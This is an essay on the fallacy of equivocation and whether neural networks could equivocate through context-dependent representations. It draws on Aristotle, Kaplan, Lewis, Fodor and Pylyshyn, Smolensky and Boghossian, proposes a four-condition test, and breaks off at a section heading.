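# Equivocation in reasoning systems whose representations depend on context

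## What equivocation is and how neural networks store concepts

Equivocation is a fallacy in which an argument uses one word in two meanings, although its conclusion follows only if the word has a single meaning. A standard example is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises: "Only man is rational; no woman is a man; so no woman is rational." In the first premise "man" means human being, and in the second it means male. The conclusion does not follow, because the premises seem connected only through the repeated word.

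Philosophers have studied this mistake since Aristotle, mostly in verbal arguments. A neural network also reaches its answers through intermediate steps, but it passes lists of numbers between them, and the meaning of a list may depend on the input. If a list could mean one thing in the early step that produces it and another in the later step that uses it, the network might reach an answer in much the same way that the syllogism reaches its conclusion. Judging whether this is possible requires knowing exactly what goes wrong in the verbal case and what a network has in place of words.

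### The middle term

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have false premises. For example, the argument that all toasters are golden, and all golden things can travel through time, so all toasters can travel through time, is valid but not sound.

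What makes a syllogism valid is the way its premises link up. They have exactly one term in common, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* gives under its traditional name, the middle term, and the conclusion joins the two terms that are left. In the example the middle term is "man", and the conclusion joins "woman" and "rational". Since "only man is rational" amounts to "all rational beings are men", the argument has this form:

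- All R are M.
- No W is M.
- So no W is R.

Medieval logicians called this form Camestres, and Aristotle's proof of it has three steps. First, since no W is M, no M is W. Second, since all R are M and no M is W, no R is W. Third, since no R is W, no W is R. The proof works for any three classes, but the second step is valid only if M is the same class in "all R are M" and "no M is W".

If H stands for humans and M for males, the premises become "all R are H" and "no W is M", which share no term. The argument has four terms, but a syllogism needs three, so logicians call the error the fallacy of four terms. If humans are the only rational beings, the actual world shows that the form is invalid, because both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

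The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example with the same structure: death is happiness, because each is "the end of life". "End" means a stopping point in the premise about death and a purpose in the premise about happiness.

Aristotle observed in the *Categories* that two things can share a name but differ in the definition that goes with it, as when people call both a living man and a figure in a picture an "animal". A man and an ox share both the name and the definition. J. L. Ackrill's translation uses "homonymous" for things that share only the name. The Latin rendering of homonymy was *aequivocatio*, as the French linguistics laboratory ICAR notes in *Fallacies 2*, and the English word "equivocation" comes from the Latin.

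Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* then builds a theory of error on this observation. People cannot bring the things they discuss into the discussion, so they use names in their place and suppose that whatever holds among the names holds among the things, much as people do with counters when they calculate. But names are finite in number and things are not, so a single name must sometimes have several meanings. One of his examples is the argument that those who know are the ones who learn, because those who know their letters learn what a teacher dictates to them. "Learn" can mean either to understand by using knowledge or to acquire knowledge. Aristotle adds that a refutation of this kind succeeds only against someone who takes the ambiguous term to have one meaning.

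### Repairing the argument

The obvious response to a charge of equivocation is to give the word one meaning throughout and restate the argument. The syllogism about women can be repaired this way in two ways. A third option is to leave the shift in meaning in place.

| Meaning of "man" | "Only man is rational" | "No woman is a man" | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| human in both premises | true | false | yes |
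| male in both premises | false | true | yes |
| human, then male | true | true | no |

The table is based on the assumption that no other animal is rational. If "man" means "human" in both premises, the argument is valid, but its second premise says that no woman is a human being. If it means "male" in both, the argument is also valid, but its first premise, that only males are rational, is nearly the same as the conclusion. Both premises are true if "man" means "human" in the first and "male" in the second, but the argument then has four terms again and is invalid. The remaining combination, "male" and then "human", makes both premises false and the argument invalid.

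So the argument is unsound whether the arguer keeps the term's meaning constant, which makes a premise false, or keeps the premises true, which makes the argument invalid. Fallacy Files, a website on logical fallacies, gives the example of someone who argues that all banks are beside rivers, so their savings bank must be beside one. If "bank" means a riverside in the premise, the premise is true but the conclusion does not follow. If it means a financial institution, the conclusion follows but the premise is false.

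The dilemma is a good test for unsoundness, but it does not show that ambiguity is to blame. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, makes this point with arguments about bats. A biology teacher says that bats are mammals and that bats fly, so some mammals fly. Although the middle term is ambiguous, there is nothing wrong with the argument. Replacing "fly" with "have handles" produces a blatant equivocation. Replacing it with "swim" produces what Stoneham regards as an ordinary argument with a false premise. Yet no single reading of "bat" makes both premises true in the swimming case either, so something else must distinguish it from the equivocation.

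Stoneham says the difference lies in the arguer's reasons. Somebody who believes that bats swim is wrong about an animal, but means the same animal throughout. Somebody who says that bats are mammals with handles has excellent reasons for each half of the claim, but one set of reasons concerns animals and the other concerns sports equipment. This person doesn't have reasons for both halves under any single meaning of "bat". In subtle cases, the wording alone doesn't show whether an argument equivocates. Stoneham adapts an argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality between all people, which individual differences make impossible. "Equality" might mean uniform outcomes or equal treatment. The argument equivocates if its proponent can't support both premises under one of those meanings, and the only way to find out is to ask for her reasons.

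From this he draws the stronger conclusion that equivocation is a failure of justification, not a logical flaw. On his account, the equivocator intends one reading, and the argument is valid under that reading, but one of its premises is unjustified. He holds that a person who intends no single reading argues invalidly but does not equivocate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies, which follows the more common view, the shift in meaning makes the argument a non sequitur.

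This disagreement makes little practical difference for people, because on both accounts the defence is to give reasons for each premise while holding the word's meaning constant. It could matter a good deal for a machine. If a system has no intentions about how to read its own internal states, then by Stoneham's definition it can make invalid inferences without ever equivocating. The usual definition requires only that a term or representation has two meanings and that the conclusion depends on its having one. Stoneham's test seems useful even without his definition, because one can trace what supports each step of an inference and check whether it supports the same reading, without settling whether anyone intended anything.

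### Faults that resemble equivocation

Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bat", which is ambiguous and not obviously vague, with "bald", which looks vague and not ambiguous. "Bald" has one meaning with no sharp boundary, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. The ancient puzzle of the heap depends on the same lack of a boundary: one stone is not a heap, and adding a stone never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no pile of stones is ever a heap. The word "heap" can keep the same sense throughout that argument.

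In amphiboly, the ambiguity is in the grammar. When Groucho Marx says he shot an elephant in his pajamas, each word has its usual meaning, but "in his pajamas" could describe either the shooting or the elephant. An argument can go wrong by switching from one structure to the other. Brackets that mark the intended structure would prevent this, but they can't resolve an ambiguous word like "man".

A plain false premise is the case of the swimming bats. The meaning stays put, the inference is valid, and the world is not as the speaker says. This matters for any attempt to find equivocation in a machine, because a wrong answer is what both faults produce. An error is evidence of equivocation only if there is independent evidence that a meaning shifted. (In information theory "equivocation" is a different notion altogether: the uncertainty about a transmitted message that remains once the receiver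 has the signal.)

### How a network stores concepts

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list, such as (0.2, 0, 1.7) for three neurons, is an activation vector. The network computes in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by weights set during training, applies a simple function to the results, and outputs a new vector.

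Most present-day language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each layer adds its output to a token's vector rather than replacing it. For example, if the vector is (1, 0) and the layer's output is (0.5, 2), the new vector is (1.5, 2). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It gives later layers access to whatever earlier layers have added.

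Multi-step inference is possible in principle because later layers can read what earlier layers add to the residual stream. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Early layers might add a representation of France, and later layers might use it to produce "euro". The representation of France is an intermediate representation, meaning that one step writes it and a later step reads it.

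Researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature, meaning a property of its input such as a reference to France, as a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. An activation vector h is then a weighted sum of these directions, h = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …, where each weight αᵢ is the strength with which the feature with direction fᵢ is present. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes this linearity as a frequent assumption. Researchers have found it fruitful, but some features seem to have a more complicated geometry.

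Colours make a convenient small example. Take a network with two neurons, and let red be the direction (1, 0) and blue the direction (0, 1). Purple is then (1, 1), red and blue together, and each neuron stands for one colour. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a second scheme, which fits three colours into the same two neurons by pointing them 120 degrees apart:

- red at (1, 0)
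- green at (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue at (−1/2, −√3/2)

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, in which active features add a false signal to the reading of another feature whose direction overlaps with theirs. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, only a few features are then active on any given input, so most possible collisions never happen.

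In the three-colour scheme, the first neuron's activation is 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and this one is an extreme case because an activation of −1/2 could mean either green or blue. As long as only one colour is present at a time, the second neuron's activation distinguishes green from blue, so the vector as a whole is unambiguous.

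Polysemantic neurons and superposition often occur together, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perpendicular directions is enough to produce this. For example, if red is at roughly (0.7, 0.7) and blue at (0.7, −0.7), the first neuron responds to both colours, so it is polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular and neither colour interferes with reading the other. The term "polysemantic" is also slightly misleading, because linguists tend to reserve "polysemy" for a word whose meanings are related, like the "in" of "in the car" and "in trouble". The features that share a neuron may be unrelated, like the two meanings of "bat".

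Words enter the network through a table that assigns each token a fixed starting vector. The layers then mix in information from the surrounding text, which in most current language models means the text before the word. The resulting vector is called a contextual embedding, and the network computes it anew for each passage. "Bat" starts with the same vector in "from the roof of the cave hung a bat" and "the baseball player picked up a bat", but after a few layers the two vectors will normally differ.

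To find out what such a vector contains, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. One could collect the vectors for "bat" from a few hundred sentences, label each sentence as about the animal or the club, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new sentences, the vector contains the distinction. A probe alone cannot show whether the later layers use it.

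### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the physical or numerical item that carries a meaning, from its content, which is what it represents on a given occasion. The distinction applies to both words and vectors. The printed word "bat", for example, is a vehicle whose content is a flying mammal in one sentence and a piece of sports equipment in another. Equivocation requires the same vehicle to have different contents on different occasions.

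For words, spelling and sound determine fairly clearly what counts as the same vehicle. In a network there are several candidates. If the vehicle is the activation of a single neuron, ambiguity is everywhere, as the neuron at −1/2 shows. If the vehicle is the whole activation vector, the ambiguity may vanish, because the two senses of "bat" have different contextual embeddings and so are different vehicles. A component along one feature direction is an intermediate case. Anyone who claims that networks equivocate has to say which of these items plays the role of the word and show that later computation relies on it.

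There is an older debate over whether anything other than public language can equivocate. The medieval logician William of Ockham accepted ambiguity in the sentences of a mental language but not in its terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that meanings in the mind cannot be strings of English words, because the mind can assign two meanings to one string. He argues that this is why readers look twice at a headline such as "Bundy Beats Date with Chair".

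Stoneham finds this persuasive only for ambiguities that people can see at a glance. He thinks that ambiguities people discover only by examining the reasons behind two beliefs may well have a counterpart in thought. He imagines a man named John who believes that one thing is F and that a different thing is F, and who infers that there are at least two Fs. John's evidence about the first thing supports its being F, but his evidence about the second supports only its having a closely related property, F*. Although John's inference is valid as he makes it and the example involves no ambiguous word, he is still in the position of an equivocator.

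John's case is a plausible model for what might happen in a machine. But the story stipulates that a single item serves in both beliefs and that the grounds for them point to different properties, whereas in a machine we would have to discover this. In the syllogism, "man" has a different content in each premise, and the conclusion follows only if the contents match. Can a vector inside a network, or some component of the network, play the same role as that word? One step would write it with one content, a later step would read it with another, and the answer would depend on the two contents being the same.

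## When a change of context makes an argument invalid

Some arguments about bats go wrong because the speaker switches between two meanings of the word "bat". "Today" has only one meaning, but an argument that uses it twice can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose somebody says "Today is Monday" a few seconds before midnight on a Monday and adds "so today is Monday" a few seconds after midnight. The premise was true when she spoke it, but the conclusion is false, even though it repeats the premise word for word.

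A neural network is probably closer to this case than to the bats, since the content of an activation vector may depend on the computation around it rather than come from a short list of separate senses. Two bodies of philosophical work are relevant to this problem. One is about how logic should treat words like "today", and the other is a long dispute about whether a network can reason at all if the content of its representations changes with context.

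### One context for the whole argument

The standard treatment of "today", "now" and "I" comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. *On the Logic of Demonstratives* (Kaplan, 1978) divides the meaning of such words into content and character. The content of an expression is what it contributes to what the speaker says on a given occasion. Its character is the rule that determines the content from the context, so content = character(context), and this rule is what a competent speaker knows. When Kaplan says "I was insulted yesterday" on 21 April 1973, the content is roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on 20 April 1973. If another person uses the same sentence, its character stays the same but its content changes. The character of "today" picks out the day of the context, so the word's content changes from Monday to Tuesday at midnight.

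In Kaplan's formal system, a context has an agent, a time, a place and a world. A sentence is valid if it is true in every context of every model. "I am here now" is valid because the agent of a context is always at its place at its time. It is not a necessary truth, since the speaker could have been somewhere else. To assess an argument, one evaluates all its premises and its conclusion in the same context. "Today is Monday, so today is Monday" is then valid, because the conclusion is true in every context where the premise is true. The midnight speaker is not a counterexample, since her two sentences belong to different contexts.

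Kaplan knew that his logic excludes changes of context during an argument. Garcia-Carpintero, in *Indexicals as Token-Reflexives* (1998), quotes his later remark that even "P, therefore P" would seem invalid if a speaker took so long over a true premise that it became false before she reached the conclusion. Kaplan answers that logic evaluates sentences paired with contexts and ignores utterances, which take time. He adds that every "now" in an argument must refer to the same time, because otherwise the language would equivocate systematically and rules such as repetition would fail. So his logic assumes that the context stays constant and describes what follows if it does.

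The assumption is harder to keep for pointing words such as "that". Someone who says "That is taller than that" while pointing at the Washington Monument and then at the Capitol changes the content of "that" mid-sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* describes two ways of handling this. Kaplan considered replacing the word with numbered words, "that₁" and "that₂", each with its own object, but English seems to have only one word "that". David Braun keeps the single word and adds to the context a list of the objects the speaker points at, with a marker for the current one. Reading "that" returns the marked object and then moves the marker to the next. The change of content causes no problem because the rule for reading the word also updates the context.

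### Arguments that cross from one context to another

The single-context rule also excludes some good arguments. In an example that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, "Tomorrow, it'll be sunny", said on one day, seems to entail "Today, it's sunny", said on the next. The inference fails within any single context, because sunshine tomorrow doesn't guarantee sunshine today. In *Context and consequence*, Zardini (2014) builds a family of logics for such cases, allowing the context to change with each new premise or conclusion.

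These logics give up rules that most people take for granted. A sentence no longer always entails itself, as the midnight case illustrates. The order and number of the premises also matter. If each sentence in an argument comes a day after the one before, "Tomorrow it will be sunny, so today it is sunny" is valid. But if the speaker adds an unrelated remark between the two, the conclusion comes two days after the premise and no longer follows. In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. Zardini can still recover the valid arguments of classical logic and of Kaplan's logic, but as logically true sentences, where one context covers the whole sentence.

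Radulescu (2015), in *The logic of indexicals*, makes a different change and lets validity depend on certain abstract relations between contexts as well as on the sentences. His *Token-Reflexivity and Repetition* applies the idea to "I am left handed, so I am left handed". On his account these words can have either of two argument forms, one valid, in which the premise and conclusion have the same speaker, and one invalid, in which they have different speakers. Neither form specifies who is speaking.

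We can treat the midnight argument the same way. If its form specifies that both sentences occur on the same day, "today is Monday, so today is Monday" is valid. If its form specifies that the conclusion occurs the next day, that argument is invalid, and "today is Monday, so yesterday was Monday" is valid instead.

Recording sameness helps only with expressions that can refer to the same thing twice. Radulescu also discusses an invented expression, θ, each occurrence of which refers to itself. One cannot infer "θ is F" from "θ is F", because the second θ refers to a different thing, which may not be F. Kaplan proposes avoiding this problem by naming each occurrence, with θ₁ for the first, and using the name in the conclusion, as in "θ is F, so θ₁ is F". Radulescu accepts that this works but thinks it describes natural languages poorly, since their speakers repeat "I" rather than name each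 occurrence.

Garcia-Carpintero thinks ordinary language already has a device of this kind in words that take their reference from earlier words. For example, "If that is older than that, then the former is older than the latter" is true whatever the speaker points at. He therefore proposes a looser account of repetition, in which the conclusion need not use the same words as the premise, as long as a competent speaker can tell from knowledge of the language alone that the two have the same content.

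Others would leave all this outside logic. Radulescu reports Timothy Williamson's view that speakers may rely on the time, place and speaker staying the same, but that the risk is theirs and not the logician's concern. That is a reasonable boundary for the discipline, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular system reasons well still has to find out whether the context stays the same.

### Reasoning without knowing which meaning applies

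All these proposals suppose that somebody can keep track of the context. In *Logic For Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis asked which inferences are still safe for a reasoner who can't. He started from relevance logic, whose advocates reject inferences from premises that have nothing to do with the conclusion. They first treated relevance as a merit separate from preserving truth, but later claimed that irrelevant inferences could lead from truth to error. That claim seemed to require true contradictions, which Lewis did not believe in, but he found a use for the logic in handling ambiguity.

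The usual advice is to settle every ambiguity before doing any logic. Lewis considers a pessimist who doubts that anyone can do this completely. The pessimist can still ask whether a sentence is true on some disambiguation, meaning that at least one way of assigning meanings to its words makes it true. Different occurrences of a word may receive different meanings. An inference is then acceptable if it never leads from premises that are each true on some disambiguation to a conclusion that is true on none.

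Suppose Nora is fishing from a riverbank. "Nora is at the bank" is true on one disambiguation and false on another. "Nora is at home" is simply false. Now consider this argument:

- Nora is at the bank or at home. (True, if "bank" means a riverside.)
- Nora is not at the bank. (True, if "bank" means a financial institution.)
- So Nora is at home. (False.)

Logicians call this form disjunctive syllogism. It is valid in classical logic because denying one alternative leaves only the other. It fails here because the alternative and its denial are both true, under different meanings of "bank", so the denial does not rule that alternative out. The inference is safe if both premises are true on every disambiguation.

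Many simpler inferences remain valid. A still follows from "A and B", "A or B" follows from A, and "A and B" follows from A and B taken separately. Chaining conditionals is invalid if "if A then B" means "not A, or B". For example, the premises "If Nora is fishing, she is at the bank" and "If she is at the bank, she is indoors" are each true on some disambiguation, but the conclusion "If Nora is fishing, she is indoors" is true on none. "She is at the bank" plays the same role as the middle term of a syllogism. In both failures, the argument depends on matching one occurrence of a sentence with another.

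"Nora is at the bank, so Nora is at the bank" is acceptable by Lewis's standard because the conclusion counts as true if at least one meaning of "bank" makes it true. The midnight argument has the same form but fails, because the time determines what "today" refers to. Truth on some disambiguation is therefore a rather weak guarantee. A conclusion can meet the standard and still mislead if the next step uses the other meaning.

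### Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for constant meanings

In the 1980s, the question of whether meaning stays constant across contexts became part of an argument about neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the proposal to model the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They defended what they called the classical view, that thinking operates on symbols built from parts, much as sentences are built from words. They granted that a network could implement such a system, but argued that the network would then explain the mechanism, and the theory of thought would remain a theory of symbols.

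Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence is that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity, and they explain it by supposing that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. But shared parts explain the connection only if they mean the same thing in both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore add a principle of compositionality, which says that a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression in which it occurs".

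Inference depends on words keeping the same meaning across contexts. "This is a brown cow" entails "this is brown" because "brown" means the same thing in both sentences. If "brown" meant brown before a noun and dead after "is", the first sentence would not entail the second.

The principle leaves room for some variation. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat idioms such as "kick the bucket" as exceptions, and "chicken" as simply ambiguous between the animal one feeds and the meat one eats. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but in their view "good" means the same thing in both cases, something like "answers to the relevant interest", and the noun determines which interest is relevant. A person can therefore know that a good flurg answers to our interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is. This resembles Kaplan's character in that a constant rule gives different results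 in different surroundings.

Their best-known example against changing meanings is this:

- Turtles are slower than rabbits.
- Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
- So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

The argument works because the same relation, "slower than", holds in both premises and is transitive: if it holds between a and b and between b and c, it holds between a and c. If "slower than" has one meaning for turtles and rabbits and another for rabbits and Ferraris, there are two relations, and we can't infer what follows from combining them just because each is transitive.

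Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that anyone who defends the inference by saying that the two relations are similar must specify a kind of similarity that guarantees the conclusion whenever the premises are true, and that nobody has done so. It is not enough that both relations are transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it does not follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

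The Ferrari argument is valid only if the relation is exactly the same throughout, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle requires only that a word make approximately the same contribution to each sentence. An approximation good enough to explain why people who understand one sentence understand another may still be too loose to make an inference valid. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't discuss this gap, and their main opponent has the most to say about it.

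### Smolensky's replies

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, accepted that the content of a network's representations varies with context. In his best-known example, he derives a representation of coffee by subtracting the activation pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. As Fodor and Pylyshyn quote him, the result would be quite different for a can, a tree or a man with coffee. The tree pattern, for instance, presumably includes no hot liquid or porcelain. The various coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and Smolensky proposed that approximate equivalence across contexts takes the place of a constant symbol, a proposal Fodor and Pylyshyn thought was little more than hand-waving.

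That judgement seems too harsh on Smolensky's overall position. He held that the exact laws of cognition describe the numerical activity of units, and that the rules of symbolic reasoning approximate them, roughly as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. On this view, a network's inferences need to preserve truth only in the circumstances where people reason well. Fodor and Pylyshyn want a guarantee that inferences preserve truth, while Smolensky offers an explanation of why a system without one might still look logical.

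Smolensky also developed a more exact answer, set out in *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990). A sentence such as "John loves the girl" has roles, like agent and patient, and fillers for them, like John and the girl. The method assigns a vector to each role and each filler, multiplies every entry of a filler by every entry of its role, and adds up the results. If fᵢ is the filler of role rᵢ, the whole structure is

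M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

where each product fᵢrᵢᵀ is a grid of numbers. To recover the filler of a role, one multiplies M by that role's vector. If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, every other filler drops out and the recovery is exact.

In a small example that leaves out the verb, the vectors are (1, 0) for John, (0, 1) for the girl, (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient. Written as a list of four numbers, "John loves the girl" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the girl loves John" is (0, 1, 1, 0). John contributes (1, 0, 0, 0) as the agent and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the patient. These two contributions are perpendicular, so they are not even approximately equivalent. But a reader that multiplies by the agent vector in the first case and the patient vector in the second gets John's vector, (1, 0), both times.

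Tensor products also answer an objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn made to earlier networks. Some connectionists had used separate primitive features for John-as-agent and John-as-patient. Nothing in such a scheme connects the two, so a network could have one without the other. In a tensor product, both are built using the same vector for John.

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that a classical symbol literally contains its parts, so a system that writes down "John loves the girl" also writes down "John". In a tensor product, the vector for John need not be present anywhere. Only the sum is present, and it is the sum that acts on the rest of the network. In their view, the components are just a way of describing the sum, so they cannot cause an inference. They also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic.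 An equally good network could represent that John loves the girl but be unable to represent that the girl loves John, so the architecture does not explain why minds are never like that.

The objection about causes seems less serious for equivocation than for the theory of mind. A later step can recover John from the sum by a fixed multiplication, and a different John component would give a different result. That is enough for the step to use the right content, even if the sum contains no separate vector for John. The other objection is harder to dismiss, because tensor products don't guarantee that the reading step uses the same role vectors as the writing step. If the reading step tries to recover the agent of "John loves the girl" with (0.9, 0.44) instead of (1, 0), it gets 0.9 times the vector for John plus 0.44 times the vector for the girl.

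### How similar is similar enough?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to find a notion of similarity that would support an inference. The usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

Suppose "slower" compares runners by a weighted score of top speed and acceleration. In the first premise the weights are (1, 0), so only top speed counts. In the second they are (0.9, 0.44), so acceleration also counts. The cosine between these two meanings is 0.9. Ann has a top speed of 2 and an acceleration of 5, Ben has 3 and 1, and Cy has 1 and 6.

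- Ann is slower than Ben, because her top speed is 2 and his is 3.
- Ben is slower than Cy, because his weighted score is about 3.1 and Cy's is about 3.5.
- But Ann is not slower than Cy. By top speed she has 2 to his 1, and by weighted score she has about 4.0 to his 3.5.

A single shift to a very similar meaning is enough to make this argument invalid. Each premise is true under the meaning used at its step, but the conclusion is false under either meaning. If the meaning stayed the same throughout, the argument would be valid but one premise would be false, which is the repair dilemma again.

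The conclusion about the turtles would still hold after the same shift, because the differences between turtles, rabbits and Ferraris are enormous. This suggests a partial answer to the challenge. The conclusion is guaranteed under the first meaning whenever the margins by which the two premises are true add up to more than 0.45 times the distance between Ben's and Cy's pairs of scores. (0.45 is the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, √(2 − 2 × 0.9).) Here the margins add up to about 1.4 and the required total is about 2.4, so there is no guarantee. Similarity can therefore support an inference, but only if the premises are true by a wide enough margin. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a similarity that works whenever the premises are true at all, and no cosine below 1 provides that when the weights really shift.

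Longer chains make the problem worse because similarity is not transitive. Each meaning can be close to the one before while the last is far from the first. The angles between successive meanings add up if the shifts all go in the same direction, while their cosines multiply if each shift goes in a new direction, perpendicular to all the meanings so far.

| Shifts of cosine 0.9 | Angle from the start, same direction | Cosine | Angle from the start, new direction each time | Cosine |
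|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26° | 0.90 | 26° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 52° | 0.62 | 36° | 0.81 |
| 3 | 78° | 0.22 | 43° | 0.73 |
| 4 | 103° | −0.23 | 49° | 0.66 |

After four shifts in the same direction, the final vector is more than 90 degrees from the original, so a step that reads it with the original meaning would get a negative signal instead of a positive one. Four shifts in unrelated directions preserve much of the original meaning, and shifts can also cancel out. All of these cases fit the description "approximately equivalent across contexts", so we can't tell from that description whether a chain of inferences is safe.

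### A working test for equivocation

None of these authors gives a test that applies to a single step inside a reasoning system. The following working test is a synthesis of their ideas and does not come from any of them. A step of an inference equivocates if all four conditions hold:

1. The step reuses a vehicle that an earlier step produced.
2. The vehicle's content at reading differs from its content at writing.
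3. The later step does not adjust for the difference.
4. The conclusion depends on the two contents being the same.

"Content at reading" means what the vehicle would represent if a step produced it anew in the context where the later step reads it. Suppose someone leaves a note on Monday that says "The parcel comes tomorrow", meaning Tuesday. If a housemate reads it on Tuesday, its content at reading is that the parcel comes on Wednesday, because that is what the same words would mean if written on Tuesday. If she concludes that nobody needs to be home that day, she has equivocated and will miss the parcel. If she checks the date and concludes that the parcel comes today, she has adjusted for the shift, and it does no harm.

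| Case | Does the content differ? | Does the reader adjust? | Does the conclusion depend on sameness? | Equivocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note read on Tuesday, taken to be about Wednesday | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Note read on Tuesday, date checked | yes | yes | no, after the adjustment | no |
| Note read on Monday evening | no | no need | yes | no |
| "Tomorrow is a day of the week", read on Tuesday | yes | no | no | no |

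The last condition is about what the inference relies on, so an inference can equivocate even when its conclusion is true. Suppose somebody says "Today is a weekday" just before midnight on Monday and "so today is a weekday" just after. The conclusion is true because Tuesday is also a weekday, but the inference still equivocates on "today", and the same words on a Friday night would lead to a false conclusion. A system could equivocate regularly and still give correct answers as long as its contexts happened to agree in the relevant respect.

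The test applies to numbers as easily as to words, because it doesn't depend on intentions, which Stoneham's definition requires, or on whether the reasoner can notice the shift. If one part of a heating controller stores the temperature as 20, in degrees Celsius, and another part reads the number as Fahrenheit, the second part will conclude that the pipes are about to freeze. If the second part also receives the unit, it can convert 20 to 68 and avoid the error. A reading of −40 would need no conversion, because it means the same temperature on both scales.

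Context-dependence is therefore harmless in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* makes a related point about whole languages, that a sentence's meaning can be determined entirely by its structure and the meanings of its words even if some words, such as "she", take their meaning from the context. Braun's moving marker, Radulescu's record of whether the speaker stays the same and Smolensky's role vectors all let a reader adjust to a change of context. The constancy that Fodor and Pylyshyn demand also prevents equivocation, because a vehicle whose content never changes cannot meet the second condition. Their Ferrari argument shows that a system with neither constancy nor adjustment has no guarantee of valid inference, but it does not show that constancy is the only remedy.

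Adjustment requires information about the context in which the vehicle was produced. Garcia-Carpintero mentions a slip of paper he puts up whenever he leaves his office, saying that he will be back soon. A visitor who doesn't know when he put it up can understand every word but can't work out when to expect him. A later layer of a network has the same problem unless the activations it reads carry some trace of the context in which the earlier layer produced them, or training has matched the two layers so closely that the later layer needs no trace.

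## Shifts of meaning that the reasoner cannot notice

If the content of a thinker's thoughts changes without her noticing, she has no reason to check for the change, whereas someone who finds a "back soon" note with no time on it knows what information is missing. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in the 1990s that a popular theory of the mind allows such unnoticed changes even in the simplest reasoning, and he took that as a reason to doubt the theory.

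According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002), content externalism holds that a person can have certain beliefs only if she is related to her environment in the right way, so two people could be exactly alike from the skin inwards and still believe different things.

The usual illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. People there call it "water", and philosophers call it "twater". Externalists hold that someone on Earth who thinks "water is wet" is thinking about H₂O while her double on Twin Earth is thinking about XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry. Tyler Burge added that content can depend on how other speakers in a thinker's community use a word.

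### Peter and the two Pavarottis

Burge also introduced the idea of slow switching, in which somebody moves a person between the two planets without her knowledge and leaves her on each long enough to acquire the local concepts. Boghossian built his best-known example on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* tells the story, it goes like this:

1. Peter, an opera fan on Earth, sees Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo and remembers it correctly.
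2. Somebody moves him to Twin Earth. Everything looks the same, and he notices nothing.
3. He goes on following opera, but the interviews he reads and the albums he buys are now Twin Pavarotti's. In time his new "Pavarotti" thoughts are about Twin Pavarotti.
4. He hears Twin Pavarotti sing, and the next day he combines this with his old memory.

His reasoning is:

- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
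- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The first premise is true of the man on Earth and the second is true of his twin. The conclusion is false, because Twin Pavarotti has never been near that lake. The middle term, "Pavarotti", changes its reference between the premises, so the inference meets all four conditions of the working test for equivocation.

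Nobody on either planet uses the name ambiguously, though, and Peter can't find the fault by thinking harder. Stoneham's method of asking for the arguer's reasons would not help him either, because Peter would cite a clear memory and last night's concert, and both would seem to him to concern one man. He would have to investigate his own history, but Faria points out in *Unsafe reasoning* (2009) that the story leaves him nothing to investigate, not even an old plane ticket in his jacket.

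### The argument against externalism

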